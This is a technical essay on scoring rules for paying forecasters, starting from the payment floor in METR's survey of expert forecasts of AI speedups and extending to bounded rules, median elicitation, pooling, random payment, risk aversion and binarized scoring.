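In the footnote about the ratio, Becker and colleagues flag a separate problem. METR elicited forecasts of *S*, the time tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it, but published the results as a percentage change in time, which depends on 1/*S*. The reciprocal of an expert's mean forecast generally differs from the mean of the reciprocal. If an expert thinks *S* will be 1 or 3 with equal chances, the mean is 2, which METR would record as a 50% time saving. But the expert expects a saving of either 0% or 67%, which averages to 33%.

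For the four log-normal beliefs, the two effects compare as follows.

| Log-spread | Saving the expert expects | Saving METR records from an honest report | Saving METR records from the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 35% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 36% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 28% | 38% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 44% | 22% |

Taking the reciprocal makes the experts look more optimistic than they are, and the floor makes them look less optimistic. In all four rows, the best report under the floor is closer than the honest report to the saving the expert expects. This is a coincidence of the belief and cut-off distance used here, so it is not a reason to use a floor. The results do suggest that the choice of ratio could have distorted METR's figures more than the floor did. At a log-spread of 0.4, taking the reciprocal adds about ten percentage points to the recorded saving, which is still small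 next to the 57-point gap between the average forecast and the measured result.

A payment for the median would have avoided the reciprocal problem, because turning a ratio upside down turns its median upside down too.

METR could also have kept its formula and asked for the inverse ratio, time with AI divided by time without. The true answer would then have been 1.19, and only forecasts of more than 81% of time saved would have earned nothing. At a log-spread of 0.4, the chance that an honest report earns nothing would fall from about 10% to 1%. The incentive to be careful would be weaker, though, because the difference between forecasts of 31% and 38% of time saved is 0.16 on METR's scale but only 0.07 on the inverse scale.

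### What a single number can't reveal

How much the floor distorts forecasts depends on beliefs that METR never saw. Two experts whose beliefs have a log-spread of 0.4 could both forecast 1.62, a time saving of 38%. One has a median of 1.5 and honestly reports the mean. The other has a median of 1.70 and a mean of 1.85, but reports 1.62 because it pays best under the floor. METR would record the same forecast for both, although the second expert's honest report would have been a saving of 46%.

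If all 88 experts were like the second one, their real views were even further from the truth than the published averages. If they ignored the payment rule or had narrow beliefs, the averages need no correction for the floor. We can't tell which from the forecasts alone. It would have helped a great deal to ask each expert how likely the answer was to be more than 1 away from their forecast. An expert who said 1% was probably not affected by the floor, while one who said 20% might have been. Asking which side the large misses would fall on would then have shown the direction of the distortion.

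### A limit on the distortion

Even without assuming a particular shape for the belief, we can bound how far the floor can move the best report. Let *m* be the mean of the belief, and let *L*(*x*) be the average loss that the floor cancels when the forecaster reports *x*, which is their average pay with the floor minus their average pay without it.

Without the floor, the average pay for reporting *x* is the average pay for reporting *m* minus *B*(*x* − *m*)²/*c*². With the floor, the forecaster also gets *L*(*x*). If *x*\* is the best report under the floor, it must earn at least as much as *m* does:

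*L*(*x*\*) − *B*(*x*\* − *m*)²/*c*² ≥ *L*(*m*).

Rearranging, and using the fact that *L*(*m*) is never negative, gives

(*x*\* − *m*)² ≤ (*c*²/*B*) × [*L*(*x*\*) − *L*(*m*)] ≤ (*c*²/*B*) × *L*(*x*\*).

The best report, *x*\*, can differ from the mean only if the floor saves the forecaster more money at *x*\* than at the mean. If the floor never applies at *x*\*, then *x*\* is the mean.

Because the limit is on the squared gap between the best report and the mean, a floor that cancels only small losses can still allow fairly large distortions. If METR's floor cancels an average loss of 50 cents, which is 1% of the maximum payment, the best report can be up to 0.1 away from the mean. An average cancelled loss of $2 allows a gap of 0.2. For the expert with a log-spread of 0.3, the floor cancels an average loss of $1.98, but the actual gap is only 0.06. The floor would have cancelled $1.68 even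 for an honest forecast, and counting only the 30-cent difference tightens the limit to 0.08.

At a log-spread of 0.6, the floor cancels an average loss of almost $62 at the best report, which is more than the maximum payment. The simple limit on the gap is then 1.11 and the tighter limit is 0.60, while the actual gap is 0.51.

A practical weakness of the limit is that *L* depends on the forecaster's private belief, so a researcher has to guess how much probability a reasonable forecaster would put on extreme outcomes and how extreme those outcomes would be. Given a full belief, the exact condition from the previous section gives the gap directly. But the limit holds for any belief with a finite variance, for a floor at any level and for forecasts of several quantities at once, so a researcher can use it to check a design before running a study.

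### A floor put there on purpose

*LLM eBay* uses the same reasoning to defend a deliberately chosen floor. In this proposed marketplace, sellers offer language models they have trained further on a particular kind of text, and buyers use the models as a starting point for their own training. A model is more useful to a buyer if its writing style is close to what the buyer wants. Sellers describe the style with a list of numbers, and they have a motive to claim whatever style is in demand.

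To check a claim, the platform runs the model on hidden prompts and measures the style of its output as a list of numbers. The claim's score is the squared length of the measured list minus the squared distance between the claim and that list. This is the quadratic rule for several quantities, plus an amount that depends only on the outcome. The platform raises any score below −0.2 to −0.2, then pays the seller the posted price plus 0.6 times the price times the score for every sale.

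An honest claim scores 1 on average. With the paper's default measurement noise, the score has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the floor is four standard deviations below the average and an honest seller has about three chances in 100,000 of hitting it. An expert in METR's study with a log-spread of 0.4 would hit the floor with a miss of about 1.5 standard deviations.

The paper proves that an honest claim earns a higher average score than a false one by at least the squared distance between the two claims, minus the average amounts the floor adds to each score. If those amounts are small for all claims near the truth, honesty is close to optimal among such claims. However, the three-in-100,000 figure covers only honest claims. A claim unrelated to the model's real style scores about −1 on average, and the floor raises that to −0.2. On the score alone, an honest claim still does better, with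 1 against −0.2, but the gap is smaller than it would be without the floor.

The smaller margin matters because sellers also earn more by selling more. The paper's main theorem states that honesty is a seller's best response only if the extra profit from buyers attracted by a false claim is no larger than the loss in score payments. Ignoring fulfillment costs, an honest seller earns 1.6 times the posted price per sale, while a seller whose claim is unrelated to the real style earns 0.4 times the price without the floor and 0.88 times with it. To be worthwhile, the false claim must therefore attract four times as many buyers without the floor, but only about 1.8 times as many with it. The platform limits the gain by showing buyers the average of the claim and the measurement, so a false claim moves a listing only half as far as the seller would like.

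The paper argues that the floor protects sellers from bad luck without weakening the deterrent, and supports this with a simulated market of 50 sellers and 500 buyers. The average error in the sellers' claims is 0.015 with or without the floor. But the simulated sellers follow an assumed formula instead of choosing the claim that pays best. They exaggerate less when the platform gives the score more weight in the payment, and the formula doesn't include the level of the floor. The simulation would therefore produce the same error with and without the floor, however much the floor changed a real seller's incentives.

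The floor does benefit sellers in the simulation, where 32% lose money without it and none do with it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that honest sellers almost never reach the floor, because removing a rule that almost never applies shouldn't cause a third of sellers to lose money. The formal model allows for extra noise in the score that the three-in-100,000 calculation leaves out, which may explain the difference. If so, the floor applies far more often than the calculation implies, and the proof that honesty is nearly optimal is correspondingly weaker.

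## Can a rule be honest, never charge the forecaster, and still pay enough to matter?

A researcher who pays for forecasts of a mean would like a payment rule that meets four conditions: an honest report earns the most on average, no forecaster ever owes money, the researcher's bill has an upper limit, and a careless answer costs the forecaster enough to notice. METR's formula meets the last three conditions but not the first. If the outcome has a known range, a rule can meet the first three, but its incentives are weak. If the outcome has no ceiling, no rule can meet even the first three.

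### When the outcome has a known range

The simplest honest rule that never charges the forecaster is a quadratic rule with a cut-off distance *c* equal to the full range of outcomes. Schlag and van der Weele (2013) use this rule in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*. They assume that the outcome lies between two known numbers *a* and *b*, and divide the squared error by (*b* − *a*)². No error can then exceed the cut-off distance, so no payment is negative and a floor at zero has no effect. The rule is still the ordinary quadratic rule, so it is strictly consistent for the mean.

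Suppose METR had been sure that *S*, the ratio its experts forecast, would lie between 0 and 5. The rule would pay

$50 × (1 − (*x* − *y*)²/25).

An expert who overreports by half a unit now loses 50 cents on average, compared with $12.50 when *c* is 1. The loss from a given misreport is inversely proportional to the square of the range, so widening the range from 5 to 10 would cut it to about 13 cents. The rule also pays people well even if they know nothing about the question. Someone who answers 2.5 without reading it is never off by more than 2.5, so they earn at least $37.50.

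### Why no other honest rule is stronger everywhere

Many rules besides the quadratic rule are consistent for the mean, but none gives a stronger incentive to tell the truth at every belief within the same payment limits. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of ways to elicit beliefs, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) prove this first for the probability of an event. Any other proper rule with the same lowest and highest payments gives a weaker incentive than the quadratic rule near at least one belief. The result extends to means.

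The tangent-line picture shows why. The expected payment lost through a small misreport depends on how fast the curve's slope rises near the true mean. Li and colleagues show that a rule can keep its payments between zero and a maximum *B* only if the tangent line at each end of the range is no more than *B* below the curve at the other end. Adding these two conditions limits the slope's total rise over a range of width *R* to 2*B*/*R*, which is $20 per unit for a $50 maximum and a range of 5. The quadratic rule reaches this limit, and its slope rises evenly across the range. A rule whose slope rises faster in one part of the range must have a slope that rises more slowly in another.

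A researcher who knows roughly where the forecasts will fall can concentrate the allowance there. In the extreme case, the slope rises all at a single threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the rule pays $50 if the forecast and the outcome are on the same side of 1.5. Otherwise it pays $50 minus $14.29 for each unit between 1.5 and the outcome, so the payment falls to zero if the forecast is below 1.5 and *S* is 5. An expert whose mean is 2 earns $7.14 more on average by forecasting above 1.5 than below it.

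Li and colleagues call such rules V-shaped, after the shape of the curve, and prove that they give the strongest possible reward for doing research. Suppose an expert starts with a mean of 1.5, and further reading will move it to either 1 or 2 with equal chances. The reading adds $3.57 to the expert's average pay under the rule with a threshold of 1.5, but only 50 cents under the quadratic rule. Li and colleagues came to the problem through peer-graded courses, where standard scoring rules had failed. A student who gives every paper the class average without reading them loses very little under a quadratic rule.

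The V-shaped rule is consistent for the mean but not strictly consistent, because every forecast above 1.5 earns the same. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a tiny amount of a strict rule removes the ties, though the incentive to distinguish 1.6 from 2 is then tiny too. A compromise is to spread the rise in slope over the interval from 1 to 2, which makes the rule strict there. Reporting 2 instead of 1.5 then costs the expert $1.79. An expert whose mean is outside the interval does best to report the nearer end, so the researcher learns only that the mean lies beyond it.

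This depends on the researcher knowing where to put the threshold. If the expert's mean will end up at either 2 or 3, a threshold of 1.5 adds no incentive to find out which. Li and colleagues show that when the researcher doesn't know the expert's starting point, no single rule can guarantee an incentive more than 32 times as large as the quadratic rule's. That is a loose bound, but it means the weak incentives come mostly from the limits on payment and would remain under a cleverer formula.

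### Why an unlimited range rules out the mean

Repair times, prices and ratios such as *S* have no natural ceiling. Suppose a rule is consistent for the mean and keeps every payment between zero and *B*, whatever the outcome. By Savage's theorem, it must have the tangent-line form. Subtract the payment for one report, *x*₁, from the payment for another, *x*₂. The amount that depends only on the outcome cancels, and what remains, with *u*′ as the slope of the curve, is

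(a number that doesn't depend on *y*) + (*u*′(*x*₂) − *u*′(*x*₁)) × *y*.

The difference between the two payments is a straight line in the outcome. Because both payments lie between zero and *B*, the difference must stay between −*B* and *B* for every outcome, however large, so the line must be flat. The curve therefore has the same slope at *x*₁ and *x*₂. This holds for any two reports, so the curve is a straight line and every report has the same tangent. The rule then pays a fee that depends on the outcome but not on the forecast.

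Savage's theorem assumes that the payments change smoothly with the report, but a second argument doesn't need that assumption. The mechanic from the earlier sections expects a mean of 2.6 hours. Suppose a rule pays between $0 and $50, and the honest report of 2.6 earns $1 more on average than a report of 3.6. Now the mechanic hears of a rare fault and gives a 1% chance to a job of 102.6 hours, reducing the other chances in proportion. This raises the mean to exactly 3.6 hours, so a rule that is strictly consistent for the mean must now pay more on average for a report of 3.6 than for 2.6.

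But the old outcomes, in the same proportions as before, still carry 99% of the weight in the mechanic's average pay. No payment exceeds $50, so the new outcome can change the gap in average pay between the two reports by at most 50 cents. The old report still pays at least 49 cents more on average, so the rule isn't strictly consistent. If the old report's original lead had been only a cent, a rarer and longer job would have given the same result.

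An almost impossible but enormous outcome can change the mean a lot, but it can barely change the expected payment if payments are bounded. No formula with both a floor at zero and a maximum payment can therefore give forecasters an incentive to report their true mean for a ratio with no upper limit, so METR could not have found one. Paying in chances of a prize doesn't help either, because a chance can't go below zero or above one.

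The argument relies on asymmetric beliefs. Schlag and van der Weele mention a scheme by Hossain and Okui that elicits the mean with no limit on the outcome, but only if the belief is symmetric and some further restrictions hold. This fits the earlier finding that the floor does no harm when a belief is symmetric with a single peak.

A researcher can also restore a known range by capping the outcome. METR could have announced that it would count any ratio above 5 as exactly 5, and used the flat quadratic rule. An expert would then have earned the most on average by reporting the mean of the capped ratio. For a log-normal belief with a median of 1.5 and a log-spread of 0.4, that mean is less than 0.001 below the ordinary mean. With a log-spread of 0.6, it is 0.03 below, whereas METR's rule moved the best report by 0.51. Honest answers to the capped question would have been best for the experts,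 but overstating by half a unit would have cost them only 50 cents.

### What happens without an upper limit

If the researcher keeps the rule against negative payments but accepts an unlimited bill, an honest rule for the mean exists for every range. One example, for a report *x* and an outcome *y*, is

(1 + *xy*)/√(1 + *x*²) + |*y*|.

The rule comes from the curve *u*(*x*) = √(1 + *x*²), which bends upward everywhere, so the rule is strictly consistent for the mean as long as the belief has one. The curve's slope, *x*/√(1 + *x*²), always lies between −1 and 1, so each tangent line falls more slowly than |*y*| rises, and adding |*y*| keeps every payment above zero.

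For quantities that can't be negative, such as *S*, the fraction is always positive, so the last term is unnecessary. Suppose METR paid $20 times the fraction. An expert who forecast 1.5 would have earned $25.08 for the slowdown METR found, and $36.06 if *S* had been exactly 1.5. If AI had made the programmers nine times as fast, the same forecast would have earned $160.86 despite being badly wrong. Every expert earns more when the outcome is larger, because the payment has to be large enough to absorb deductions without falling below zero. This would be a poor way to pay the mechanic, who could earn more by working slowly.

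The incentive is no stronger than before. An expert with a mean of 1.5 who reports 2 gives up 28 cents out of an average payment of $36. Scaling up the rule would raise the penalty and the average payment in the same proportion.

Some theorists set no cap on payments. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* requires only that payments are never negative, and looks for the rule that gets the expert to do the research at the lowest expected cost. Liu and Saona say they impose a cap because a limit on the average payment alone would still allow very large payments in unlikely cases, and a research budget has to cover whatever payment falls due.

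### The median escapes

A forecast of the median can be honest, never negative and capped, all at once, with no limit on the outcome. Let *g* be any function that always increases, from 0 for the lowest possible outcome towards 1 for the highest. Then pay

*B* × (1 − |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*y*)|).

Both *g*(*x*) and *g*(*y*) lie between 0 and 1, so the payment lies between zero and *B*. The penalty is absolute error on the scale given by *g*, so the forecaster still does best by reporting the median. It is one of Gneiting's generalized piecewise linear functions. Because *g* is bounded, its expected value is always finite, and the rule is strictly consistent for every belief, even one with an infinite mean.

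The rare fault that made every rule for the mean fail does not cause the same problem for the median. Adding a 1% chance of a 102.6-hour job raises the mechanic's mean by an hour but leaves the median at two hours. A median depends on how likely the outcome is to fall on either side of it, and a rare event changes those probabilities little, however extreme it is.

For a positive ratio, a convenient choice is *g*(*s*) = *s*/(1 + *s*). For METR's ratio, *g*(*s*) is the time a task takes without AI divided by the sum of the times with and without it. Inverting the ratio gives the other share, so *g*(1/*s*) = 1 − *g*(*s*). The gap between *g*(forecast) and *g*(outcome), and therefore the payment, is the same whichever way up the ratio is written.

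The median economist in METR's study forecast a ratio of 1.6, and METR's main estimate corresponds to 0.84. The shares are 1.6/2.6 = 0.615 and 0.84/1.84 = 0.457, which differ by 0.159. With a $50 maximum, the economist earns $50 × (1 − 0.159) = $42.06. If METR had asked for the inverse ratio, time with AI divided by time without it, the forecast would have been 0.625 and the outcome 1.19. The shares would then be 0.385 and 0.543, and the payment would again be $42.06. METR's own formula would have paid $21.15 for the original ratio and $34.04 for the inverse.

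This removes the reciprocal problem that Becker and colleagues flagged, since the median of 1/*S* is the reciprocal of the median of *S*.

The incentives are moderate because the scale pays well even for poor forecasts. The most optimistic forecast in the study, a ratio of 9, would have earned $27.83. The function *g* can rise by only 1 in total, so a researcher has to choose where it rises fastest, as with the slope of the curve for the mean. Squaring the ratio first, so that *g*(*s*) = *s*²/(1 + *s*²), makes *g* steeper for ratios near 1 and keeps the payment the same whichever way up the ratio is written. The median economist would then have earned $34.74, and the most optimistic forecaster $21.30.

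The table compares the rules for an expert whose honest answer is 1.5 and who reports 2. For the median rules, the expert's belief is log-normal with a log-spread of 0.4. Every rule except the uncapped one pays at most $50.

| Rule | Feature it draws out | Possible payments | Average cost of reporting 2 instead of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, *c* = 1, no floor | Mean | Up to $50, no lower limit | $12.50 |
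| Quadratic, *c* = 5, range 0 to 5 | Mean | $0 to $50 | $0.50 |
| Slope rises only between 1 and 2, range 0 to 5 | Mean, if between 1 and 2 | $0 to $50 | $1.79 |
| $20 × (1 + *xy*)/√(1 + *x*²) | Mean | Above $0, no upper limit | $0.28 |
| Median rule, *g* = *s*/(1 + *s*) | Median | $0 to $50 | $0.91 |
| Median rule, *g* = *s*²/(1 + *s*²) | Median | $0 to $50 | $1.41 |

None of the rules that never charge the forecaster comes close to the $12.50 of the rule that can. The median rules are still better value than the flat quadratic rule for someone who would accept a median, and they need no assumption about the range.

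The median is no substitute when the researcher needs an average, as the garage does when it plans a month of jobs. The researcher can instead ask for several quantiles, such as the values that the outcome has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below, and estimate the mean from them. Each quantile has a bounded rule of the same kind. Eyting and Schmidt (2021) tested a version of this in a laboratory, asking for several point predictions and using straight-line penalties to set the chance of a prize. It was faster than the usual method of giving probabilities for intervals fixed in advance, and participants found it less difficult.

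### Covering losses in advance

Researchers who want to keep the quadratic rule for an unlimited quantity have several options, which preserve honesty to different degrees. Paying only a few forecasters, chosen at random, does not change the best report. An endowment preserves honesty exactly only if it covers the largest possible loss. A floor on the total over many questions preserves it only approximately.

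An endowment is a sum that the researcher gives each forecaster at the start and from which losses come out. Adding the same amount *E* to every payment doesn't change the best report. It also gives nothing that a change in *B* and *c* couldn't give, because

*E* + *B*(1 − (*x* − *y*)²/*c*²) = (*E* + *B*)(1 − (*x* − *y*)²/*d*²), where *d* = *c*√((*E* + *B*)/*B*).

Adding an endowment to a quadratic rule gives another quadratic rule with a larger maximum payment and a longer cut-off distance. If METR had kept its $50 maximum and cut-off distance of 1, each expert would have needed an endowment of $1,200 to avoid owing money after an error of 5. With 88 experts, METR would have had to set aside $110,000, and it would have paid out nearly all of that money because most experts would have missed by far less than 5. METR's actual offer could have cost at most about $5,900.

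With a smaller endowment, the floor remains but takes effect only at larger errors. With $150 each, the rule pays at most $200 and reaches zero at an error of 2. For an expert with a median of 1.5 and a log-spread of 0.4, the gap between the mean and the best report shrinks from 0.17 to 0.04. With a log-spread of 0.6, it shrinks from 0.51 to 0.24. The endowment must also be money the forecaster can lose, so a guaranteed fee for turning up does not count.

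### A floor on the total

When a forecaster answers many questions, the researcher can add up the quadratic payments, including the negative ones, and apply the floor only to the total. A bad miss on one question then reduces the forecaster's earnings from the others.

Suppose the garage pays the mechanic for forecasts of several unrelated jobs. Each job has a 70% chance of taking the manual's time and a 30% chance of taking three times as long. As before, *B* is $50, *c* is 1, and the honest report is 1.6. The table shows the best single report to give for every job when the floor applies only to the total.

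| Number of jobs | Best report | Cost of honesty per job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | $12.60 |
| 10 | 1.43 | $0.97 |
| 40 | 1.57 | $0.05 |

With ten jobs, an honest mechanic ends with a negative total only if at least five run long, which has a 15% chance. The mechanic can ignore those cases when choosing a report, and in the remaining cases jobs run long a little less than 30% of the time. With 40 jobs, a negative total is less likely, and the best report is nearly honest. It never becomes exactly honest, however many jobs there are, because a negative total is always possible.

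Pooling works only if the errors are largely independent. If all ten jobs depend on whether the same supplier sends faulty parts, they will all run long or none will, and the mechanic is in the same position as in the first row. Forecasts about AI may well be like this, since someone who overrates it on one question will probably do so on the next. The mechanic must also submit every forecast before learning any result. Otherwise, a mechanic whose total is far below zero with one question left loses nothing by guessing wildly.

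Pooling costs money too. Forty jobs at $50 each come to $2,000, and if the garage divides a single $50 among them, a misreport on any one job costs the forecaster a fortieth as much. A researcher could save money by having the forecaster answer every question and paying for only one, drawn at random, but the distortion returns in full if the floor applies to that question, because no other earnings can absorb the loss.

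### Large payments to a few

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope combined pooling with random selection when they asked experts to predict the results of an experiment on motivation. In the experiment, online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes under 18 different schemes of pay and encouragement. DellaVigna and Pope (2015), in *Expert Forecasts of Real-Effort Experiment*, the public registration of their design, planned to show about 300 experts the average scores for three of the schemes and to ask for predictions of the other 15. Five of the people who completed the survey, drawn at random, would each receive

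$1,000 − (mean squared error)/200.

The mean squared error is the average, over the 15 predictions, of the squared gap between the prediction and the actual score. Paying according to this error is a quadratic rule for a list of means, so it rewards an honest forecast of each mean. The payment reaches zero when the root mean squared error is about 447 points. Someone who missed every score by 200 points would still receive $800.

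The rule could in principle leave a forecaster owing money. The survey's sliders ran from 1,000 to 2,500 points, and DellaVigna and Pope knew that every actual average lay between 1,200 and 2,300. The largest possible miss was 1,300 points, and a forecaster who missed by that much on all 15 questions would have had a payoff of −$7,450. The registration sets no floor, but it hardly needed one. The three known scores of 1,522, 2,028 and 2,175 gave the experts a good idea of the scale, and nobody trying to answer well would have missed by an average of 447 points, enough to reduce the payment to zero.

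The random draw doesn't change the incentive to report honestly, because an expert's chance of selection is the same whatever they forecast. The draw multiplies the average pay for every report by the same number, so the report with the highest average pay stays the same. The draw must not depend on accuracy, however, since a prize for the most accurate forecaster creates a contest with different incentives.

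Paying only a few forecasters, chosen at random, doesn't change the best report under either a good or a bad rule. If METR had drawn five experts and paid them larger sums under its floored formula, the best report would have been just as far from the mean. The draw doesn't strengthen a risk-neutral forecaster's incentive either. If all 300 experts had completed the survey, each would have had a one in 60 chance of being drawn, so a $1,000 payment would have been worth $16.67 on average. Misstating one of the 15 predictions by 100 points would have cost an expert $3.33 if drawn, or about six cents on average.

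Using a draw let DellaVigna and Pope cap the bill at $5,000, however many people took part, and offer a sum large enough to get a professor's attention. METR could have used a draw to afford the full endowment. Paying five experts up to $1,250 each would have cost at most $6,250, close to what it offered. For ratios up to 5, this would have kept the mean as the best report without charging anyone, and an expert who overstated it by half a unit would have lost $12.50 if drawn. With five of the 88 experts drawn, that is an average loss of 71 cents.

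## What if forecasters dislike risk?

Paying up to $1,250 to each of five experts drawn from 88 is worth the same on average as paying every expert up to $71, but only a risk-neutral expert would be indifferent, and many people prefer a steadier payment. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, cite evidence that laboratory subjects avoid risk even in small gambles. Risk-averse experts may misreport even under a quadratic rule with no floor.

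Liu and Saona show this with the analyst from an earlier section, who gives a project a 75% chance of success under a quadratic rule that pays at most $100. An honest report earns $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of $81.25. A report of 50% earns $75 whatever happens. Someone who dislikes risk enough will report 50% to get the sure $75.

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a *utility function*, *u*, which gives the satisfaction a person gets from each sum of money. They usually assume that people choose whatever gives them the most satisfaction on average. A *risk-averse* person's utility function flattens as the sum grows, so each extra dollar adds less satisfaction. The table compares three analysts who all believe 75%. The value of a report is the sure sum the analyst would accept in place of its uncertain payment.

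| Analyst's utility for a payment of *z* dollars | Value of reporting 75% | Value of reporting 50% | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* (risk-neutral) | $81.25 | $75.00 | 75% |
| √*z* | $79.48 | $75.00 | 69% |
| 1 − e^(−0.0244*z*) | $74.58 | $75.00 | 62% |

Both risk-averse analysts would swap a coin flip between $100 and nothing for a sure $25. But they shade their forecasts by different amounts, and only the one with exponential utility prefers the sure $75 to reporting honestly.

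### Shading towards the middle

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that this pattern is general. Under any smooth, strictly proper rule that treats both outcomes alike, a risk-averse forecaster reports a probability between 50% and their true belief, and a more risk-averse forecaster goes closer to 50%. The best report satisfies

reported odds = true odds × *u*′(pay if the event happens) / *u*′(pay if it doesn't),

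where *u*′ is the satisfaction from one extra dollar. An analyst who thinks success likely earns more if the project succeeds. An extra dollar is worth less to them in that case, so the ratio is below one and the reported odds fall.

The exponential analyst's shading also depends on the stakes. If the researcher offers a maximum of $10 instead of $100, the best report rises from 62% to 73%. With a maximum of $1,250, it falls to 52%. Healy lists small stakes as one of Savage's two remedies for risk aversion. Paying only five experts, chosen at random, does not reduce the shading, because each expert reports as if they had already been chosen. The square-root analyst reports 69% at any of these stakes. A fixed fee on top of the payment would bring the square-root analyst's report closer to the truth but would not change the exponential analyst's.

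With three or more outcomes, risk aversion pulls the reported probabilities closer together. Suppose two forecasters assess different projects. The first gives equal chances to a large success, a small success and a failure. The second gives a large success 68% and a failure 32%, and rules out a small success. The second therefore thinks failure is slightly less likely. Under a logarithmic rule and a particular exponential utility function, the first honestly reports a 33% chance of failure, but the second reports 41%. A firm that trusted both reports and cared only about avoiding failure would wrongly choose the first forecaster's project.

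### Single-number forecasts

A forecast of the mean shifts for the same reason, but not towards any fixed middle. Under the quadratic rule, a risk-averse forecaster does best by reporting a weighted mean of the possible outcomes. Each outcome's weight is its probability times the marginal utility *u*′ of its payment, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. Outcomes with lower payments therefore get more weight relative to their probability.

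Suppose the mechanic who gives a 10% chance to a ten-hour job is offered a maximum payment of $50 with a cut-off distance of eight hours, so that no payment is negative. An honest report of 2.6 hours earns at least $48 if the job takes one, two or three hours, but only $7.22 if it takes ten. A mechanic with square-root utility does best by reporting about 3.2 hours, giving up a little money on ordinary jobs to earn more if the job takes ten hours. If the mechanic's belief is symmetric, the mean is still the best report, because outcomes equally far above and below it are equally likely and pay the same when the mechanic reports the mean. Bhattacharya and Pfleiderer proved this in 1985.

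A floor at zero pushes the report away from a long tail, and risk aversion can partly cancel that effect. For the expert in METR's study whose belief had a median of 1.5 and a log-spread of 0.4, the honest report was the mean, 1.62, and the best risk-neutral report was 1.46. With square-root utility, the best report is about 1.51. For an extremely risk-averse expert, any payment is nearly as good as the full $50, so METR's rule works like a cut-off payment with a distance of 1. The best report is then about 1.62, which matches the mean only by coincidence.

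Asking for the median does not avoid the problem. According to *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016), scoring rules for quantiles can fail to elicit the true quantile from a risk-averse forecaster.

### Correcting for a known attitude

A researcher who knows the forecaster's utility function can undo the distortion by choosing payments whose utility equals the original score. If the utility function is √*z*, the researcher squares the score. An analyst with a 75% belief then earns $87.89 or $19.14 for an honest report, depending on the outcome, and a sure $56.25 for reporting 50%. The analyst's utility is proportional to the ordinary quadratic score, so an honest report again maximizes expected utility.

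Liu and Saona work out every proper rule for a yes-or-no event when the expert has a known exponential utility function, 1 − e^(−θ*s*) for a payment *s*, where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. The tangent-line picture still applies if the researcher replaces each payment *s* with e^(−θ*s*). The expert wants this quantity to be low, so the curve now bends downward and the lines lie on or above it.

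The correction fails if the researcher is wrong about the forecaster's attitude to risk. For example, under the squared rule, a risk-neutral analyst with a 75% belief does best by claiming 100%. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller add that measurements of risk aversion are noisy and can vary with a person's mood. The two risk-averse analysts in the table would give the same answer to the coin-flip question, but each needs a different rule.

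People may also distort probabilities, for instance by treating a 1% chance as if it were larger. Carvalho shows that such a person misreports even under a rule designed for their utility function. Another approach is to keep the ordinary rule and correct the reports afterwards. Earlier corrections for people who distort probabilities covered only the quadratic rule and half the range of beliefs. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker extended them to the whole range and to every proper rule with bounded payments for yes-or-no events. For a large group, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give a formula that recovers the average belief from the distribution of attitudes to risk, without measuring each person's.

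### No cash rule works for everyone

A single rule that worked for every degree of risk aversion would make these corrections unnecessary. But Liu and Saona prove that, for a yes-or-no event, the researcher can learn at most which side of 50% the expert is on from such a rule. The rule must either pay the same amount whatever the expert reports, or pay a fixed higher sum if the outcome the expert called more likely happens and a fixed lower sum if it doesn't. (A few other payments are possible for reports of exactly 0% or 100%.)

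The proof starts with an expert so risk-averse that only the lowest possible payment matters. For this expert to be honest at every belief, all reports short of certainty must have the same lowest payment. If two reports both pay that amount when the project fails, they must also pay the same when it succeeds, or everyone would choose the one that pays more. Likewise, two reports that pay the lowest amount on success must pay the same on failure. That leaves at most two different offers, one that pays more on success and one that pays more on failure. An extremely risk-averse expert switches between them at a belief of 50%, and less risk-averse experts switch at the same point only if the two higher payments are equal.

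This rule still gives the expert a reason to do research. Suppose the higher sum is $1 and the lower is zero, and research will move the expert's belief from 50% to either 75% or 25%. The research raises the chance of winning the dollar from 50% to 75%, so a risk-neutral expert would spend up to 25 cents on it. Liu and Saona calculate that some risk-averse experts would spend up to about 26 cents, but that the amount falls to zero as risk aversion becomes extreme.

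### Paying in chances of a prize

Savage's other remedy was to let the forecast change the chance of winning a fixed prize. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller trace the idea to Smith, who in 1961 described probability as a currency by imagining a diamond hidden in a large pile of beeswax. Each extra ounce of wax a person receives raises their chance of getting the diamond by the same amount.

Hossain and Okui turned this into a general method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), published in 2013 as *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. Schlag and van der Weele independently developed essentially the same scheme. The method elicits a mean as follows.

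1. The forecaster reports *x*.
2. The outcome *y* arrives, and the researcher calculates the loss, (*x* − *y*)².
3. The researcher draws a threshold at random between 0 and an upper limit *M*, with every value equally likely.
4. The forecaster wins a fixed prize if the loss is below the threshold, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing.

If the loss is never more than *M*, the chance that the threshold exceeds it is 1 − (*x* − *y*)²/*M*. Averaged over the forecaster's belief, the chance of winning is

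*P* = 1 − (average squared error)/*M*,

which is highest when *x* is the mean.

The forecaster's average utility is *P* × *u*(prize) + (1 − *P*) × *u*(smaller prize), which equals *u*(smaller prize) + *P* × [*u*(prize) − *u*(smaller prize)]. The report affects only *P*. The term in brackets is positive for anyone who prefers the larger prize, so the report with the highest *P* is best whatever the shape of *u*. With a $50 prize and *M* at 64, the mechanic who forecasts 2.6 hours has an 89.6% chance of winning, and overstating by an hour lowers the chance by 1.6 percentage points. Reporting 2.6 is therefore best whether the mechanic likes or dislikes risk.

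The same proof works for any loss function, so scoring by absolute error leads forecasters to report their median. It also covers people who don't maximize expected utility, provided they always prefer a higher chance of the better prize. Under prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and judge gains and losses differently, Hossain and Okui also require that losing not feel like a gain, so the researcher shouldn't pay a consolation prize.

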